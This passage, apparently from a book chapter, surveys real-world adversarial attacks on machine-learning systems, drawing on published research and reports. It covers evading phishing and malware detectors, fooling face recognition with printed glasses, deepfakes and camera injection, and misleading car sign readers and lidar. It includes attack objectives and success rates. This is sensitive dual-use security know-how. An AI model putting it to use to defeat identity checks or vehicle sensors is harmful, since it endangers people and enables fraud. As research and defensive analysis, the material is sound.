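Skylight's researchers were testing a product, but Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) wanted to know what criminals do. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, they searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, so they asked a security company for data from a phishing detector in daily use. The detector used deep learning to judge whether a page imitated the look of a well-known brand's website.

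In July 2022 alone, experts needed to review about 9,000 phishing pages that the detector could not classify confidently. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Two researchers examined 100 of the others and tried to infer how each page had caused this. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) reprint the counts in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* The most common tactic was to alter the style of the company's name (25 pages), followed by a blurry logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages omitted the company's name, 13 had no logo, and only three used masking. The full counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics.

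These tricks are decades old, and Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used gradients to find them. Their findings are good evidence that crude changes can cause problems for a modern detector, but much weaker evidence that criminals never optimise their pages, because of how the sample was obtained.

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how a commercial detector of this type, at a company they call Sigma, sorts pages. For a page that isn't one of a brand's own, the system compares the page's highest similarity score with two thresholds. It treats a score above the upper threshold as phishing and one below the lower threshold as harmless, and queues only the pages in between for human analysts. If the July 2022 detector worked the same way, the 9,000 pages were partial successes for the attackers. A well-optimised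 page would have scored below the lower threshold and never reached the analysts or the researchers.

Explanations of why a phishing page evaded a detector are also guesses. A phisher may have blurred a logo to defeat the detector, or may just have copied a bad image. Yuan and colleagues point out that only the attacker could confirm the strategy, and that without access to the detector they could not check whether the visible flaw had caused the error. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

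A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to fool a person, and a change that helps with one may hurt with the other. Yuan and colleagues tested this with 470 people. Half judged a mix of legitimate and ordinary phishing pages, and the other half judged a mix of legitimate and adversarial phishing pages. The researchers had made some of the adversarial pages themselves, and real phishers had made the others. Three of the researchers' four kinds of change, such as a new background image, left the pages about as deceptive as ordinary phishing pages, but people spotted pages with added typos more often. They also spotted the real phishers' adversarial pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. However, the participants knew that they were looking for phishing, and ordinary visitors don't. When Draganovic and colleagues gave no such warning to 126 people, some well-made pages that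 had evaded Sigma's detector deceived most of them, including IT experts.

Attackers probably prefer simple methods largely because they take less time and effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Criminals may well prefer the faster team's approach, since extra queries take little effort and a phishing page doesn't stay useful for long. They also have to beat more than one model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers. The early ones are built to stop attacks at scale, and few events reach the deep learning in the last layer.

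Newer work supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) examined 6,000 detection failures by hand and found that attackers could use relatively simple strategies to evade detection. Removing the logo is enough to defeat a detector that identifies brands by their logos. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the practical threat to network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in computer traffic, comes from changes that require no queries to the model or knowledge of it. It also says there is no concrete evidence that real intruders use gradients, but that claim comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, so it shouldn't count as a second finding.

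Gradients can still help an attacker choose which positions in a file to change. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used them this way and then tried various candidate changes. Trying more candidates at each step improved the attack only up to a point, because the gradient had already identified the positions that mattered. The paper also considers an attacker who runs the same kind of search with random changes instead of gradients, which would probably take more attempts.

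Language models could make simple evasion even cheaper for attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who said that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious watermark, not the optimisation. A language model can write many different versions of a lure or a piece of code. If this lowers the cost of varying attacks, filters will face more evasion without any increase in the use of gradients, and researchers who look only for signs of optimisation will miss the change.

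### What the attacker gains when the filter is wrong

If a malware scanner wrongly passes an attachment and an employee opens it, the program runs under her account. It can read her files and send mail as her, but it can't read a colleague's files unless she can. An administrator who opened the same attachment would give the program an administrator's powers, although the scanner's mistake would be the same. If the program then exploits a bug in the operating system to gain more powers, that is elevation of privilege, but the flaw that allows it is in the operating system.

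An attacker who fools a malware scanner gets past an obstacle but gains no authority from the scanner. His program runs with the same rights it would have on the same computer without a scanner. This holds even if one regards the scanner as enforcing a rule against running malware, which the attacker has broken.

The objection holds for a computer that runs only programs that a model has labelled safe. The label gives a program permission to run that it would not otherwise have under anyone's account. An attacker who obtains the label by deceiving the model therefore gains something he wasn't authorised to have, which can fairly be called elevation of privilege. The two computers could use the same model and make the same error on the same file, differing only in what happens to a program when the model gives no answer.

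Phishing also involves identity spoofing, but the targets are the visitor and the bank rather than the detector. The page poses as the bank's to the visitor, and the phisher later poses as the visitor to the bank. Both could happen if no detector existed. A detector based on visual similarity flags pages that look like a brand they don't belong to. To evade it, the phisher needs a page that looks like the bank's to the visitor but not to the model, which is presumably why a slightly blurred logo is useful.

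### Making harmless mail look malicious

An attacker can also aim for the opposite error. Suppose a forum emails its members a daily digest of new comments. The attacker posts a comment full of phrases typical of scams, and the members' mail filters move the whole digest to the spam folder. He hasn't read anyone's mail or gained any rights. Posting comments is allowed, and the filter's model is unchanged. But the members no longer receive messages they asked for, so this is denial of service. (If he instead sent out spam that imitated the digest and waited for the filter to learn from it, he would be changing the model, which is a different attack.)

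The same error can do more damage on a computer. A scanner that wrongly quarantines a program makes it unavailable to everyone who depends on it, and if the file belongs to the operating system, the machine may stop working. The attacker doesn't own the harmless file, however, so he has a malware author's freedom only if he can get some of his own content into it, as he did with the digest.

The attacker does not face this difficulty if he targets the analysts who review alarms. At five minutes a page, they would need 750 hours to review the 9,000 uncertain pages of July 2022. An attacker could double that work by submitting 9,000 more pages, all harmless but designed to fall in the same uncertain band. The company might respond by narrowing the band to reduce the number of reviews. If it did this by letting more pages through, the denial of service against the analysts would also help some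 real phishing evade the filter.

NIST's taxonomy has no obvious place for a false alarm caused by a crafted input. Apart from energy-latency attacks, all the availability violations that Vassilev and colleagues list against predictive models involve tampering with the training data or the model, so the false alarm falls under integrity with the rest of evasion. That category correctly describes the filter's mistake but not its effect on users, who stop receiving a legitimate email such as a digest and need the mail administrator to give them a way to recover it from quarantine.

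False alarms are a problem even when nobody causes them on purpose. The phishing detector that Yuan and colleagues built for their study caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. If one page in a thousand were phishing, among 100,000 pages it would catch 98 of the 100 phishing pages and raise about 4,000 false alarms. Few people would keep such a detector switched on. Draganovic and colleagues report that companies tune the detectors they use to keep false alarms low, which lets a significant number of phishing sites through.

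Companies can also exempt files they know to be harmless, but an attacker may be able to imitate whatever qualifies a file for the exemption. SC Media traced the bias in Cylance's product to its programmers, who had whitelisted certain files from a video game, perhaps to stop the antivirus from flagging them. The strings Skylight appended to malware came from that game.

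## Face recognition and identity checks

A face-recognition system decides who somebody is, so an attacker who fools it may pass as another person, whereas fooling a malware filter only gets something dangerous accepted as safe.

### How a system decides that two faces match

The software finds the face in a picture, brings it to a standard size and position, and passes it to a neural network. The network returns a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, called an embedding. Training pushes the network to give similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for different people. To compare a new photograph x with a stored photograph y, the system computes a similarity score from their embeddings e(x) and e(y), often the cosine of the angle between them:

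s(x, y) = e(x) · e(y) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(y)‖).

It declares a match if the score reaches a threshold τ, which the operator chooses.

A one-to-one check compares the new picture with one stored picture of the person the user claims to be. Krebs on Security (2022) describes such a check at ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies. The applicant uploads a driving licence or passport and then takes a live selfie, which ID.me compares with the picture on the document. A one-to-many check compares the new picture with every entry on a list, such as people the police are looking for or employees who may enter a building.

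Longer lists produce more accidental matches. If a stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching any one entry, and the entries are independent, he has about a 10% chance of matching someone on a list of 10,000. An operator can reduce these matches by raising the match threshold τ, but the system then rejects more people it should recognise. Human Rights Watch's *Facial Recognition Problems Denying US Workers Unemployment Lifeline* (2021) describes Lucy, who was barely making rent when Texas refused her unemployment benefits after she failed the automated identity check, although she seemed eligible.

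An attacker who is dodging wants the score against his own stored picture to fall below the threshold τ, while one who is impersonating a particular victim wants the score against the victim's picture to reach τ. Dodging is usually easier because the attacker's embedding can move away from that of his stored picture in many directions, but to impersonate someone it has to land close to the victim's. Raising τ makes impersonation harder and dodging easier.

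### The printed eyeglass frames of 2016

In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed in *Accessorize to a Crime* that a person wearing printed glasses could evade face recognition or impersonate someone else. They first altered whole faces digitally, which worked in every attempt with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning a picture introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, so such small changes would be lost in the physical world. They therefore confined the changes to eyeglass frames, which cover about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours change as much as necessary.

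To impersonate a target t, they searched for one pattern r that would work on a whole set of photographs x of the wearer:

minimise Σₓ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r).

The first term shrinks as the network becomes more confident that the wearer is t. TV penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera may not capture, and NPS penalises colours that the printer can't produce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these two terms. During the search, Sharif and colleagues shifted and rotated the frames slightly at random, so that the pattern would still work when the glasses moved on the wearer's face. For dodging, they instead made the network less confident in the wearer's true identity. The search took up to about four and a half hours on a laptop, and the print cost about 22 cents.

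Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without exterior windows, keeping a neutral expression and a fixed distance from the camera. The researchers had full knowledge of the two networks they attacked. Each network picked the most probable name from a fixed list, of 10 people in one case and 143 in the other, rather than comparing pairs of embeddings. The last column of the table includes only impersonations in which the network's confidence exceeded a threshold, 0.85 for the shorter list and 0.90 for the longer one.

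| Wearer | Names on the list | Dodging | Impersonation target | Success | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 41 | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| Woman, 24 | 10 | 97% | The 24-year-old man | 88% | 75% |
| Man, 24 | 10 | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| Man, 41 | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| Man, 24 | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

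All three people could dodge recognition, though the younger man needed larger frames against the 10-name network. He never fooled it with the standard frames, perhaps because he was the only one of the three who wore glasses in the training photographs. Success at impersonation depended heavily on who wore the frames and whom they were impersonating. A success rate of one in six might be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts, but the threshold reduced that rate to zero.

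The glasses were tested on three cooperative people in one room, so the results don't establish how often they would work on a street. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service whose workings they did not know. They impersonated all four targets they tried, with an average of between 25 and 134 queries, but they edited image files and never printed the glasses. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) later improved the glasses for both aims in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, and Cohen and Sharif (2023), in *Accessorize in the Dark*, adapted physical attacks to near-infrared face recognition, which is common in access control.

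### The same glasses at a watchlist and at a login

The network labelled every picture of the 41-year-old man in his second pair of impersonation glasses as John Malkovich, so it never identified him correctly. If he wore them past a camera set up to detect him, the system would fail to raise an alarm. He would have evaded it in the narrow sense, without gaining access to anything, and it wouldn't matter to him whose name the system returned, or whether it returned one at all.

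An attacker commits identity spoofing if he wears glasses that make a face recognition lock accept him as John Malkovich. The lock then gives him Malkovich's privileges, such as entering an office or reading messages. He is not authorised to have them, but he needs no second flaw to get them, and the software that grants them is working correctly. If the lock also asks for a password, the glasses alone will not open it.

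Whether an attacker needs to avoid a match or produce one depends on what a match does, not on how many pictures the system stores. A staff entrance may compare each face with a list of 500 employees, and an intruder who resembles any of them gets in. Like a watchlist, this is a one-to-many check, but a match opens the door instead of raising an alarm. Glasses designed only to prevent a match wouldn't help an intruder there, since they would keep even a real employee out.

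### Presentation attacks and their error rates

Biometrics engineers call these attacks "presentation attacks". The multi-part standard ISO/IEC 30107, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines one as a presentation to the capture device "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". The attacker may hold up a photograph, wear a mask or alter his own fingerprints. Under the standard, an attacker is an impostor if he wants the system to recognise him as somebody else, and a concealer if he wants to avoid being recognised as anyone enrolled in it. This distinction is nearly the same as the one between impersonation and dodging.

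Printed glasses fit the definition, but liveness detection, a common defence, would probably miss them. It looks for signs of a living person in front of the camera, such as a pulse or a turn of the head on request. This can expose a photograph or a mask, but the person wearing the glasses is alive and can turn his head.

In the part of the standard on testing, ISO/IEC gives separate error rates for the attack detector and for the system as a whole. The most useful ones are these:

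| Rate | Share that it measures |
|---|---|
| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | Attacks of one type that the detector takes for genuine |
| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | Genuine presentations that the detector takes for attacks |
| IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) | Impostor attacks of one type that a one-to-one system accepts |
| CAPNIR (concealer attack presentation non-identification rate) | Concealer attacks of one type in which a one-to-many system fails to return the concealer's own entry |

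Suppose a mask gets past the detector in 20% of attempts, and the matching software accepts half of those as the victim. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is 20%, but the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is 10%. Someone using the same mask to conceal his identity doesn't need to match the victim. He needs to pass the detector and avoid matching his own record, so neither figure gives his chance of success.

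Testers report results for each type of attack separately because an average can hide a serious weakness. ISO/IEC compares two detectors on ten types of fake. The first catches every fake of nine types but none of the tenth, or 90% overall, while the second catches 85% of each type. An attacker who discovers the tenth type will get past the first detector every time, despite its higher average. A more skilled tester may also find a higher error rate for the same type of attack, and ISO/IEC warns that different laboratories may not reproduce each other's results.

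### Injection attacks behind the camera

An attacker can also bypass the camera. In an injection attack, he replaces the picture or video after capture and before the software extracts the facial features. He might install a virtual camera, which is a program that passes a prepared video to the identity check as if it came from a webcam, or run the app on an emulated phone.

An injection attack crosses a different trust boundary from a presentation attack. In a presentation attack, the camera accurately records a false scene and the operator can trust the data that arrives, whereas an injection attack supplies false data. Under STRIDE, this would count as tampering with a data flow, and the usual remedies come from ordinary computer security, such as checking that the app and device are genuine. To inject data at a border gate, an attacker would have to break into the operator's equipment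 or its connections. In a remote check, the camera is in the applicant's own phone or laptop, which the operator does not control.

Injection also lets the attacker send the exact pixel values he has computed, without printing them, so the delicate whole-face changes that Sharif and colleagues considered impractical become possible again. He may not need them, because a deepfake, an artificial video that shows the victim's face, can match the victim's stored picture simply by looking like the victim. In that case the matching software correctly detects the resemblance, but the system wrongly accepts it as proof that the victim is present.

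The ISO/IEC standard on presentation attacks lists nine points at which someone could attack a biometric system but covers only attacks on the sensor. A general standard on evaluating biometric security (ISO/IEC, 2025) also excludes communication channels. The European standards committee CEN addressed this gap in November 2024 with the technical specification *Biometric data injection attack detection*, which explains how to test a product against both the method of injection and the false material injected. The specification is provisional and has an initial life of three years. After two years, CEN will ask its members whether to make it a full European standard.

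The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is still a working draft. Its summary follows the European text almost word for word. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned year of publication. Kévin Carta, the editor of both documents, also directs CLR Labs, a French laboratory that tests products against the European one, as he states in *Injection attack* (2025). He therefore has both relevant experience and a commercial interest in the standard's success.

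In 2026 the face-recognition company Paravision proposed a discussion group on biometric injection attacks, complaining that there is "no shared way of talking about injection attacks" (Biometric Update, *Paravision proposes Kantara discussion group on biometric injection attacks*). According to the proposal, customers may not understand how injection differs from deepfakes. "Deepfake" describes the material and "injection" describes the route, so someone who plays a deepfake on a tablet in front of a webcam is making a presentation attack rather than an injection attack.

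### Masks, wigs and unemployment benefits

Attacks on ID.me's identity checks are among the best-known real cases. Vassilev and colleagues report that the company, which verified identities for state agencies paying unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool those checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes, or pictures and videos of others.

The figure counts only attempts that ID.me noticed, so it doesn't measure how many succeeded unnoticed. The company also had a business interest in the scale of fraud. Vice's *Facial Recognition Failures Are Locking People Out of Unemployment Systems* followed public estimates of national losses by ID.me's chief executive, which rose from $100 billion to $400 billion within months in 2021. He disputed the first figure and said his later estimates reflected more data. An estimate of national losses is much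 more speculative than a count of rejected selfies, but nobody outside the company seems to have checked the count either.

Vassilev and colleagues also describe a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors in 2022, used various wigs and verified fake driving licences through ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing ID.me Identity Verification* probably describes the same case, but reports at least 180 false claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021 and at least $3.4 million in payments. In that account, the man put stolen personal details on fake licences.

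NIST's taxonomy classifies both avoiding recognition and impersonating someone else as evasion in the broad sense. But someone who claims a stranger's benefits wants the system to recognise him as that stranger. In STRIDE this is identity spoofing, and the false identity lets him collect the stranger's payment.

The wigs complicate the second case. ID.me compared the selfie with the licence, so a forger who put his own photograph on the licence would not have to resemble the victim. The face-matching software would correctly match the two pictures, and the false evidence would be the licence. A wig would be more useful against a check of stored selfies. Reuters' *Spending to fight U.S. unemployment fraud brings boost* reported that ID.me kept selfies to check against later, and a man applying under many names would not want his new selfie to match the earlier ones. If he wore the wigs for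 that reason, he was an impostor in the licence check and a concealer in the check against stored selfies, and the concealment can fairly be called "evasion".

### Attacks on identity checks in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence comes mostly from companies that sell or test defences. Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* reports a 2026 talk by Chris Allgrove of Ingenium, a biometrics testing laboratory. He considered detectors of presentation attacks fairly mature and said the industry's main fear was injection. He said attackers commonly inject replayed videos and deepfakes using virtual cameras, video capture cards and emulated phones. He also described online communities that explain how to carry out these attacks, one of which has 45,000 users.

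Injection appeals to attackers because it is easy to repeat at scale. Someone with a working virtual camera can try again with another face and another name, whereas someone in a mask has to sit in front of a camera for each attempt. Biometric Update, a trade publication, and the research firm Goode Intelligence forecast 122 million injection attempts in 2026 and more than 301 million in 2028. They published these numbers to promote a report that they sell, and the forecast doesn't show how many attempts will succeed. Another Biometric Update article, *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, gives a figure of more than 4 billion attacks by 2028, apparently by mistake, because the report's announcement uses that number for the checks that products will perform.

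Haider, in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, cites a November 2024 alert to banks from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. The alert lists a customer's use of a third-party webcam plugin during live verification as a sign of possible deepfake fraud. This sign concerns how the video reaches the bank, which staff can often check more reliably than they can judge a face by eye.

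Public test results for deployed products are mostly favourable. CLR Labs tested an identity-verification product from Innovatrics against the European specification and found that it missed no attacks (an APCER of zero) and wrongly flagged 1.3% of genuine attempts (the BPCER), according to Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection*. Ethical hackers from Citadelo had earlier spent 16 days trying to get false video past Innovatrics' checks. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* reports that they failed, but this is the two companies' own account.

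Vendors have little reason to publicise tests their products failed, so these results can't represent the market. Even if a laboratory made 100 independent attempts and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be about 3%. A BPCER of 1.3% would mean wrongly stopping 13,000 of every million honest applicants.

None of these results measures how well optimised patterns like those on the glasses work against a deployed check. Fraudsters may have little use for such patterns, because an attacker who can inject a convincing video of the victim can already get past the face matcher. The only other software the attacker has to fool is the detector that looks for injected or artificial video.

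### Protesters, fraudsters and the word "attacker"

Some people have good reasons to defeat face recognition. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that security researchers too readily treat everyone who interferes with a system as malicious. Their main example is a protester who hides from a state that uses face recognition to suppress dissent. Another is a photographer who alters pictures of a protest before posting them, so that software can't identify the people in them. People under surveillance often can't opt out of the system or vote on whether to have it, and evasion may be their only protection.

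Albert and colleagues therefore think that making face recognition more robust can do harm. They imagine an arms race in which dissidents wear masks and the state buys software that recognises covered faces. The dissidents try adversarial clothing and then adversarial glasses, and the state finally identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues admit that this may seem far-fetched. Masks are more plausible than printed glasses, which have to be made for a particular wearer and work best against a known model. But the argument applies to masks too, because robust software would also defeat them.

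Tools that help protesters evade face recognition also serve fraud. Albert and colleagues concede that a face-recognition system can't tell whether a person in a mask is a protester or a bank robber, and ISO/IEC notes that attack detection cannot infer intent. A method published for protesters is therefore also available to robbers. The choice between dodging and impersonation doesn't separate good motives from bad ones either. A robber also wants to dodge, and a protester whose glasses make the software identify them as someone else may lead the police to an innocent person. Sharif and colleagues saw this problem and also tried to stop software from detecting a face at all. They succeeded on all 20 pictures they tried, using accessories such as a wig and a winter hat and some further changes to the pixels, though only digitally.

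The disagreement is easier to settle for particular defences. Checking that a video sent to a benefits agency came from a real camera protects people from identity theft without helping a street camera to recognise a masked protester. A matching network that recognises faces behind masks and glasses is harder to justify by the need to prevent identity theft alone, because its maker could sell it both to the agency and to the police of an authoritarian state. Albert and colleagues want vendors to refuse to harden systems for customers who would use them against protesters, but they acknowledge that voluntary rules have done little to restrain spyware sellers.

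"Attacker" is still a usable word if it means only someone who acts against the operator's policy. ISO/IEC similarly defines a genuine presentation as one made as the system's policy intends. This definition makes the protester an attacker but leaves open whether she is doing anything wrong. A threat model for a street camera should name the operator whose policy it protects, and a protester could write another in which that operator is the adversary. Even a phone's owner can be an attacker in this sense. ISO/IEC mentions someone who is forced to unlock her phone and disguises her face so that it will reject her.

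## Road signs, cameras and lidar in driving systems

Someone near the road can influence what a driving system detects without an account or a connection to the car. The system has to rely on camera images of whatever is beside the road and, if the car has a lidar, on the light that returns when the sensor sends out laser pulses to measure distances.

An attacker can alter an object, such as by putting stickers on a stop sign. The camera records the altered sign accurately, but the model misclassifies it. An attacker can also leave the road unchanged and send the sensor a forged signal, such as a laser pulse that a lidar registers as an echo. Both methods can make a car stop unnecessarily or fail to stop, but they require different defences.

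### Making one sticker work from many positions

A camera in a moving car takes many pictures of the same sign, each at a different distance and angle and sometimes in different light. A pattern computed for one picture may fail on the next. The attacker therefore looks for one pattern d that works well on average:

minimise λ‖M·d‖ + NPS(d) + averageᵢ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d)), t).

Here xᵢ is one picture of the sign, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and J is the model's loss on that label. M is a mask, a grid with ones where a sticker may go and zeros elsewhere, so the search can't alter the background. Tᵢ turns and resizes the pattern to match the sign in picture i. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty on large changes, and NPS penalises colours that a printer can't produce, as in the search for the eyeglass frames.

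Suppose pattern A has a loss of 0.1 from straight ahead and 4.1 from the side, while pattern B has a loss of 1.0 from both positions. The search minimizes average loss, so it selects B (1.0) over A (2.1), although A works better from straight ahead. But a low average doesn't guarantee that a pattern works from every position, and the attack may fail if the car reads the sign correctly even once.

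In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used this method on stop signs. They estimated the average from photographs taken under varied conditions and from images with artificially altered cropping and brightness. They first ran the search over the sign's whole surface to find where changes had the most effect, then limited the stickers to those areas. Some stickers imitated graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

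They photographed each sign from 15 positions up to 40 feet away. They also filmed from a phone mounted on a car as they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away. They tested every tenth frame of the video. They had trained two classifiers themselves, one on American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs added. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the chosen speed limit instead of "stop".

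| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers imitating graffiti | American signs | 66.7% | None reported |
| Black and white blocks | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white blocks | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these successes were narrow. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the American classifier scored the sign with the blocks 0.37 for "speed limit 45" and 0.31 for "stop". Eykholt and colleagues also had full knowledge of both models and cropped every picture by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the two classifiers gave the chosen label an average of 70% and 60% of the time, respectively. They still gave some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, which could be just as dangerous at a junction.

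A car needs a detector, a model that finds the sign in the whole scene, because its camera images aren't cropped by hand. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that detectors of the time still recognised the stickered signs. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. This showed that such an attack was possible, but not whether it would work on a car on sale to the public.

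### Commercial cars that remember signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands popular in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including Eykholt's, and built each one against two publicly available models. They then used the roof of a car park to drive the cars past stop signs and 25 mph signs.

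This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and model, and they tried each one three times. Twenty-eight combinations never worked. The other two worked every time, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models that the attacks weren't built for. Three attempts are too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally, since one that works one time in five would fail all three about half the time. The cars also travelled at only 5 mph. Even so, the results are strong evidence that success against a research model is a poor predictor of success against a particular car.

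Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is removed. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars treated the sign as still present until they had passed that spot.

To see why this matters, divide the approach to a sign into n intervals, each long enough for the car to store what it recognises. If an attack succeeds in each interval with probability p, independently of the others, then

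P(hide a real sign) = pⁿ and P(show a false one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five independent frames, it has a 3% chance of hiding a sign in all five and a 97% chance of making the car report a false sign in at least one. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to Eykholt's attack, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The attack hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but they estimated that it would keep the sign hidden for a whole approach only 6.6% of the time.

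The assumption of independence probably exaggerates the difference, because a sticker that works at 20 metres is more likely than average to work at 18 metres. Memory also can't explain most of the results from the car park roof. All six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on the one car that didn't store its sign in memory failed, and the car that missed the stop sign did store stop signs.

Their calculation also treats a hiding attack as a failure if the car recognises the sign at any point before passing it. This is reasonable if the car only displays the sign on its dashboard. But a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop even if it brakes hard, so a car that brakes automatically can't stop in time if it first recognises a stop sign at 10 metres.

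Later work supports the prediction that false signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested false speed limit and "children crossing" signs on cars from two leading brands. The researchers cleared each car's memory between runs, and the cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. An attacker could put up a genuine 5 km/h sign without optimisation, so an adversarial one is more useful only if people don't recognise it as a speed limit. Other researchers still test on a smaller scale. The physical test in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) used research models and signs printed on A4 paper.

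### Projected signs and pedestrians

An attacker can also change a scene with light, as in Microsoft's example of coloured light on a stop sign. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla on Autopilot braked. They also made the Tesla stop in the road by inserting a road sign into a digital billboard advertisement for a fraction of a second.

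A pedestrian projected onto the road and a road sign shown on a billboard look like a pedestrian and a road sign to people too. The model recognises what each picture shows, but the driving system wrongly treats the flat picture as a solid body or the billboard as a source of traffic rules. The attacker therefore doesn't need the model's gradients. Nassi and colleagues proposed checking a detected object's lighting, surroundings, surface and depth in the camera image. A lidar could help with a projected pedestrian, because it would measure only the flat road. It would help less with a sign on a billboard, because the billboard is a solid surface.

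Unlike stickers, a projection leaves nothing behind after the attacker turns it off, so an investigator who arrives later would find an undamaged road and a car with no sign of intrusion.

### How lidar measures distance

A lidar fires a pulse of infrared light and times the echo. If the echo arrives after a time t, the distance to the object is

d = c·t/2,

where c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. The calculation divides by two because the light travels there and back. An echo after 100 nanoseconds puts the object 15 metres away. If the lidar accepts a forged pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the real echo would have, it places the object 15 metres further away than it is. By repeating this measurement in many directions, the lidar builds a point cloud, a three-dimensional map made of separate points.

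An attacker who answers a lidar pulse as soon as it arrives can only create points beyond his own position, because his reply can't reach the lidar sooner than an ordinary echo from the same position. To place a point closer to the car, he has to predict when the lidar will fire next. Many newer lidars vary their timing at random, which makes the prediction fail. To remove an object, an attacker instead overwrites the real echoes so that too few points remain where the object stands.

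*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an attack in which a mirror beside the road redirects the lidar's own pulses, without the attacker having to forge any light. The lidar measures the travel time correctly but calculates position as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so an object can appear in the wrong place or disappear. The false point cloud resembles the result of a laser attack, although the attacker has altered the scene.

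Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed in *PhantomLiDAR* that attackers can manipulate lidar output with electromagnetic interference instead of light. According to *ATLAS* (2026), a set of tests for models that process lidar data, this method has injected 16,000 false points, compared with 140 in an early laser attack.

### The forged obstacle of 2019

A few false lidar points may not be enough to make a driving system detect an obstacle. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first repeated an existing laser attack against Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They tried different shapes and angles, but Apollo's neural network never detected an obstacle. They could reliably forge about 60 points, while a real vehicle can produce as many as a thousand.

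Cao and colleagues then used optimisation to choose the arrangement of the points. Apollo divides the area around the car into a grid, and its network gives each cell a probability of belonging to an obstacle and a confidence score. They searched for arrangements that would raise both numbers at a chosen spot in front of the car, using only rotations, shifts and stretches of patterns that their laser could produce. With 60 points and full knowledge of the model, they created an obstacle in about 75% of attempts on recorded lidar data. The network classified all of these obstacles as vehicles.

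This attack combines signal spoofing with an adversarial example. The laser can add false points to the data, and the optimisation makes the network report them as a vehicle.

Cao and colleagues put the altered data into Apollo's simulator, where the car stopped from 43 km/h within one second. This would take a deceleration of about 1.2 times gravity, more than most cars can achieve. The simulator has no physics engine and moves the car exactly as the software plans, so the result shows only that the software decided to stop. In another simulation, a false obstacle kept the car waiting at a junction after the light had turned green. Cao and colleagues had not aimed a laser at a moving car and said that only road tests could show whether this was feasible.

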